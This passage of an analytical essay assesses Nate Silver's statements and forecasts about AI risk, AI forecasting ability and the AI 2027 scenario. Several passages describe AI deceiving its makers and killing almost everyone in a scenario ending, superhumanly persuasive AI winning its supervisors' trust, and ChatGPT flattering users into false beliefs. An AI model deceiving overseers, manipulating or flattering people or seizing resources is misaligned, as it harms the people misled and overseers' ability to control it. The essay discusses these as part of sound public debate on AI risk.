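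Cowen was right about most such attacks, because a chemical attack that kills thousands of people is a disaster but far from the end of humanity. Silver's stronger reply drew on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has described a possible future invention that would let any one person destroy the world and leave nobody able to defend against it. Silver added that humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for only a few generations. An invention like the one Bostrom described would meet Cowen's standard, and it would not require an AI that has its own goals or forecasts especially well.

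Silver also said that AIs had turned out more human-like than people expected, which he called "a positive update". He didn't explain why, but an AI that has learned from human writing may be easier to understand than the alien minds imagined in older thought experiments. This is less reassuring about misuse, because a human-like AI could still help someone commit murder.

Silver thought the people most worried about AI overlooked political constraints and how well humans adapt. When Silver praised Mowshowitz as levelheaded, Cowen found the word funny for someone who "thinks it's going to kill us all".

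The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan the day that conversation was recorded, and Silver and Konnikova discussed it on *Risky Business* soon afterwards. Pushkin describes the plan's main themes as deregulation, open-source AI and "anti-woke" models, and sums up the hosts' verdict as "not bad?" So Silver's fear of a government speeding up AI did not lead him to reject the plan.

### Nate Soares and the case for a complete stop

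In November 2025, Silver and Konnikova interviewed Nate Soares, who thinks 20% is far too low an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. Pushkin Industries acknowledged that his call for a complete stop might sound extreme while the media were talking about low-quality AI content and a financial bubble.

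Soares argued that very few of the goals an AI might have would leave people alive. As he and Yudkowsky explain in their book, engineers train an AI until it behaves well rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and the drives that produce good behavior in training may produce different behavior once the AI is much more powerful. Humans, for example, evolved a taste for sugar because it helped them survive, and then invented sweeteners with no calories. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, so a superintelligence would take what people need to live, even if it didn't hate anyone.

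Silver had told Wiblin a year earlier that people sometimes take Bostrom's best-known thought experiment too literally. In it, an AI with the goal of making paperclips destroys humanity to make more of them. Soares's argument does not depend on any particular goal, but it does depend on how training selects among possible goals. If most imaginable goals are deadly but training reliably produces the rare safe ones, counting the deadly goals is a poor way to estimate the risk.

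Silver asked Soares whether he was overconfident. The book defends its confidence by arguing that some outcomes are easy to predict even when the path to them is not. Nobody can predict where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the ice will melt. The comparison works only if researchers understand the goals of future AIs about as well as physicists understand heat. Otherwise, a forecaster has good reason to put the probability of catastrophe well below 100%.

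Silver also raised the view that AI is a normal technology, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal, so a normal technology can still be important. They object to treating AI as a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Silver was partly sympathetic. Two months earlier, he had told ChinaTalk there was a 50% chance that AI would matter more than the internet or the car without fundamentally changing how people deal with one another.

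Much of the disagreement is about what AI will become. Soares and Yudkowsky warn about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, and a person can accept that warning while doubting that anyone will build it soon. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the AI people will have, a complete stop would give up a technology comparable to electricity to avoid a danger that may never arise.

Silver's most concrete question was why an AI would bother to kill farmers in Mexico, who are no threat to it. The book's answer is that they would die as a side effect, much as ants die when people put up a building. An AI that kept adding factories and power plants would eventually need the farmers' land, or heat the planet until nothing could grow. It might also kill people to prevent them from building a rival AI.

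That answer assumes the AI keeps expanding and doesn't care about people at all. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up very little by leaving the planet alone. Soares and Yudkowsky think it would take the Earth's share too, killing the farmers, unless it had some reason not to. They and more hopeful researchers disagree about whether training would give it even a weak reason.

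### The race in 2026

Some of Silver's readers thought AI companies could not deliver what he was worried about. Under his post "The singularity won't be gentle", one commenter argued that AI had improved quickly at programming because so much code is public, and that fields such as materials science would be harder to automate. Another suspected the companies of "Theranos"-style exaggeration, after the blood-testing startup that collapsed in a fraud scandal, but did not call it outright fraud.

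Silver became more critical of the AI companies. He wrote in his introduction to a conversation with Jasmine Sun that Silicon Valley was out of touch with the rest of the country's concerns. On 24 November 2026, he went much further, calling the situation "increasingly unhinged". He said it seemed "insane" that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs were racing toward "recursive superintelligence", meaning AI that reaches superintelligence by improving itself. He thought they had no confident plan to control it, "let alone align it with broader human interests".

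In this passage, Silver condemns the race without asking for a pause or a ban. But the passage is hard to reconcile with his 2024 argument for waiting, in which he assumed that people would still be able to press the button in ten years.

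## How fast did Silver expect AI to improve, and was he right?

Silver's case for waiting assumed that AI would improve slowly enough for people to change their minds. His most precise forecast of its speed was about his own field, election forecasting. In July 2024, Cowen asked him on Conversations with Tyler to imagine an AI that interviewed him for half an hour about the next presidential election and then made the forecast in his place. Silver thought AI would take longer to take over election forecasting than most kinds of work, because the data are sparse and the forecaster often has to make judgment calls. Gallup first polled a presidential race in 1936, so in 2024 a modeler had only 22 past elections with polls to learn from.

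Cowen then set a lower standard and asked when an AI would be as good as a superforecaster. He guessed three to four years, perhaps two, while Silver said "15 or 20".

By July 2025, both men's forecasts had changed. On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen remembered Silver's forecast as at least 10 to 15 years and his own as two to three. Silver said 10 to 15 was "probably about right", while Cowen now said one to two.

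| Forecast made | Cowen's date for parity | Silver's date for parity |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 2027–28, perhaps 2026 | 2039–44 |
| July 2025 | 2026–27 | 2035–40 |

Silver's date had moved about four years closer, though neither he nor Cowen mentioned it. The shift is odd because he put the year's AI progress at only the 40th percentile of his expectations, meaning he would have given faster progress about a 60% chance. He may have accepted Cowen's version of what he had said.

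### Why Silver expected a long wait

Silver thought prediction was a hard skill and that life experience probably helped. In 2024 he was sure that AI already beat people at some kinds of prediction, such as using millions of records to predict who would respond to a spam email, but he thought less structured questions would be harder. A year later he distinguished static problems, such as math problems, from systems like elections and poker games, where the inputs keep changing as other people react.

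Cowen's best evidence was the Math Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest high-school students. In 2024 he had cited a forecast that AI would win it within a year, and by July 2025 AI had reached the gold-medal standard. Silver suspected some "teaching to the test", since AI companies knew a medal would bring prestige. Cowen replied that a test covers what people think is important, so they ought to teach it. Silver also wondered whether the answers were in the training data. Even if they weren't, he thought something like the Lucas critique might apply to AI. The economist Robert Lucas warned that patterns in past data can break down when policy changes, because people change their behavior too.

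Silver's favorite counterexample was poker. In *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker* (Silver Bulletin, May 2025), he called language models "closer to underrated than overrated" and said he used them almost every day, but he could not see why they got the basics of the game wrong. On Risky Business, he and Konnikova discussed what this meant for AGI. He told Cowen the models played badly because nobody had trained them on poker data and they could not work out the general patterns from mediocre written analysis of hands. Solvers, which do learn from poker data, play very well but can take minutes over a decision that a person makes in seconds.

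Cowen thought Silver was overrating superforecasters, whom he described as disciplined people with good methods, "not Einsteins". He guessed that if five of them wrote a five-page prompt for GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release, AI would already match them. Silver doubted that anyone could pass on a way of thinking like that. His partner, an artist, has a very good eye for art, but Silver thought copying his partner's taste would probably make him a B+ judge at best, and a B+ trader often loses money.

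The comparison with art is weak because a forecast, unlike a judgment of a painting, can be checked against what happens. An AI can therefore learn from outcomes as well as from the habits of good forecasters. Silver's point about trading is stronger, because even a very good forecaster loses in a market if the competition is slightly better.

### AI against superforecasters

The exchange drew little argument at first. Bill Benzon reposted most of it without comment in New Savanna's *Nate Silver on AI and AI as superforcasters* (2025). That autumn, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, opened with the two men's forecasts and asked which was more likely to be right. The three work on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing comparison of human and AI forecasts. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from data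 series, such as whether riots in the Philippines will become more frequent, and half from prediction sites, such as whether anyone will walk on Mars by 2030. Nobody knows the answers yet, so they cannot be in the training data, and one of Silver's objections to the Math Olympiad does not apply.

ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, after adjustment for question difficulty. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from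 December 2025 to January 2028. They judged Cowen "closer to the mark". Their interval ended more than seven years before Silver's began.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, three months before Silver complained about ChatGPT's poker. So language models could already come fairly close to superforecasters while playing poker badly, which made poker a poor guide to how soon they would catch up.

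The projection held in a later update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which put the gap at 0.017. AI then caught up a few months early. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was only about 15%, so the case that they have caught up is weaker.

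Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their predictions in a single exercise in 2024. The newest AI systems never answered the same questions, so the institute has to use statistics to compare them with the superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the answer, but the institute accepts that the comparison gets less reliable with time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

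A critic writing as Dominus (2026) found another problem with ForecastBench, which gives many of its entrants the current market price for questions taken from prediction sites. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. An entrant can score about as well as the price by copying it, as GPT-4.5 did almost exactly in 2025, so a tie on these questions shows little about who would do better on questions that no market has priced.

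The forecasting website Metaculus avoids part of this problem by having people and AI bots answer the same questions at the same time and hiding the people's forecasts from the bots. From January to April 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters competed with a team of the best bots on 99 questions. On a scale where zero means a tie and a negative score means the bots lost, the bots scored −1.25, a difference that could easily be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, they had scored −20.03. Compared individually, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

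That last result matters because Cowen had asked about matching one superforecaster, not a team. Metaculus's professionals are an elite group, though, and two bots beat the weakest of them. Metaculus also warns that luck strongly affects individual rankings.

Evidence from bettors is less careful but bears directly on Silver's remark about B+ traders. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander thinks such profits may come from diligence more than judgment, because an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week and take small opportunities that no person has time to find. Silver told ChinaTalk that a good answer delivered quickly often makes more money than a perfect one delivered slowly. Bots are faster than people on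 prediction markets, though Silver had counted quick judgment as a human advantage over machines.

Silver's forecast was far too slow. AI had roughly caught up with superforecasters two years after he said it would take 15 or 20. To defend his forecast, even a reader who accepts every objection to ForecastBench would have to believe that the small remaining gap will last until the mid-2030s. Many superforecasters were less confident than Silver that they would stay ahead of AI. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat their ForecastBench score by 2028, although Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the institute's summary of the survey.

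Silver may still be right that forecasting is different from chess, where computers left people far behind. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They think these events are so random that the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. Astral Codex Ten treats their prediction as a good test of whether AI will far surpass people at other skills, and predicts a decisive answer by about mid-2028. The November 2028 election will be the next real test of Cowen's first question, whether an AI could take over Silver's presidential forecast.

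### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of very rapid progress, came out in April 2025. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote the scenario with Alexander's help. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds an AI in early 2027 that programs better than any person. Copies of this AI speed up OpenBrain's research, which produces better AI that speeds up the research again. This loop is the "intelligence explosion" that Silver doubted, and in the scenario it leads to superintelligence within about a year.

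The story splits when a committee of executives and officials learns that the AI may be deceiving its makers. In one ending they keep racing against China, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other they slow down and regain control, and by about 2029 there are robots everywhere, fusion power and cures for many diseases.

Silver had commented on a draft of the scenario, and he and Konnikova discussed the finished version on *Risky Business* on 17 April. He thought AI that could do most desk work was close. He was much less sure that superintelligence would follow, and he would have bet against the scenario's physical technologies arriving on its dates. He also thought the scenario left out politics, a public backlash and practical bottlenecks. An AI might design a fusion reactor in an afternoon, but people would still have to get permission to build it, pour the concrete and wait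 for parts.

Silver's complaint about the politics in *AI 2027* is a little unfair. The scenario includes an anti-AI protest in Washington, and its two endings depend on a decision by a committee that includes government officials. But the public never forces anyone to slow down. The politics takes place mostly among a few powerful people, while Silver spends much of his working life studying how millions of voters react.

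In the first half of 2024, Silver became less convinced that superintelligence was inevitable. He thought AI might level off at the ability of a very smart human generalist. He also found it plausible that language models revealed more about the mathematical structure of language than about the intelligence of AI. By 2025 he was no longer embarrassed to say that ChatGPT "thinks", but he still doubted that a model trained on fairly simple data would extrapolate far beyond it. He told ChinaTalk that language models are good partly because they learn from human writing and feedback. In pure mathematics, they can reason beyond what people have written, but he was less sure they could do that in politics, where answers can't be proved right.

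This argument is weakest in fields where outcomes provide feedback. Poker solvers became better than people without imitating them, and forecasters can learn from what happens. The argument is stronger in fields where feedback comes slowly or never. A president rarely finds out what would have happened under a different policy, and an AI adviser wouldn't either.

In June 2025, Silver went to Manifest in Berkeley, where he met some of the people who take most seriously the idea that superintelligence might soon transform the world. When he got back, he and Konnikova explained on Risky Business why they had both become more skeptical of it.

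### Could AI persuade people without their noticing?

In *AI 2027*, the most advanced AIs are superhumanly persuasive, which helps them win the trust of the people who are supposed to supervise them. Silver thought people would notice an AI trying to manipulate them and resist. Konnikova, who had studied con artists for her book *The Confidence Game*, disagreed. She cited con artists' success as evidence that people can be influenced without realizing it. Victims of a good con think they are making their own decisions and may never learn otherwise.

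Silver explained his view more fully to ChinaTalk that September. He expected people to distrust what AI writes, although he admitted he might be more skeptical than most. He also thought an AI's tricks would stop working over time, as those in fundraising emails do. He made the same point about politicians, saying that the first candidate to copy a successful rival's style may gain something, but the fifth may look like a bad imitation.

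That is a good argument about mass persuasion, because voters can compare the messages they receive. A con artist works in private, fits the story to one victim and needs it to work only once. A long conversation with a chatbot is more like a con than a fundraising campaign, so victims have much less chance to learn.

Silver gave ChinaTalk an example that supports Konnikova's view. He said chatbots were very good at flattery, and that ChatGPT had encouraged some people to believe they had discovered a new law of physics. Those people did not notice the flattery. As far as anyone knows, ChatGPT had no plan to deceive them, and a system that did might deceive people more effectively.

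Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, Konnikova still has reason to worry, because an AI only as persuasive as a trained con artist could talk to millions of victims at once.

### The rest of the record

Most of Silver's other forecasts are harder to score, because he gave no date or because the date is still years away.

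| Forecast | Made | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will take 15 or 20 years to match superforecasters | July 2024 | Wrong |
| AI that can do most desk work is close | April 2025 | No exact date, but progress has been fast |
| The public will turn against AI | April 2025 | Right so far |
| The physical technologies in *AI 2027* will arrive late | April 2025 | Not due until about 2028–30 |
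| Superintelligence is not assured | 2024 and 2025 | Open |
| Even odds that AI transforms human affairs within about 30 years | September 2025 | Not due for decades |

The last forecast comes from ChinaTalk, where Silver gave a 25% chance that AI "just blows our socks off" fairly soon, a 25% chance that it does so in one to three decades, and a 50% chance that it is very important without remaking human affairs. No single outcome can prove these odds wrong, but other forecasters have since raised their expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, both groups expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 when surveyed in April and May 2026 than they had in the summer of 2025, shortly before Silver gave his forecast. The institute measured impact on Silver's own Technological Richter Scale.

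The best evidence on desk work comes from software. METR, a research group that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length, in hours of skilled human work, of the tasks it completes half the time. In March 2025, just before the *AI 2027* episode, the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

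Silver was right that AI would soon do a great deal of desk work. But a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours, and METR mostly tests software tasks, where answers are often easy to check. By Silver's definition of AGI, someone could reasonably say either that it has arrived or that it is a year or two away.

The backlash against AI arrived sooner than the bottlenecks. By the summer of 2026, Silver was asking Jasmine Sun why everyone hated data centers, and by the fall hostility to AI was an issue in the midterms. But the backlash had not visibly slowed AI progress, which was speeding up according to METR's figures. Silver thought a backlash would make the scenario's dates less likely, and so far he has been right about the public's mood but not about its effect.

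The *AI 2027* forecasts have changed more than once. They moved later after the scenario was published, and until late 2026 even the most bullish forecaster gave only even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Then the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reported that all its forecasters considered this likely in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI down. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, which would be an early stage of the loop that Silver doubted. But faster research need not lead to an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last and researchers may run short of computing power for their experiments.

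Silver's tone also changed in 2026. Early in the year he published "The singularity won't be gentle". One commenter quoted his phrase "profound and unpredictable political impacts" and asked what they would be. Another, a programmer, thought the disruption was coming quickly, because the newest models already wrote code faster and mostly better than he did. By November, Silver was attacking the labs for racing toward superintelligence that improves itself, an outcome he had considered doubtful 16 months earlier. He did not say whether or when he expected them to get there.
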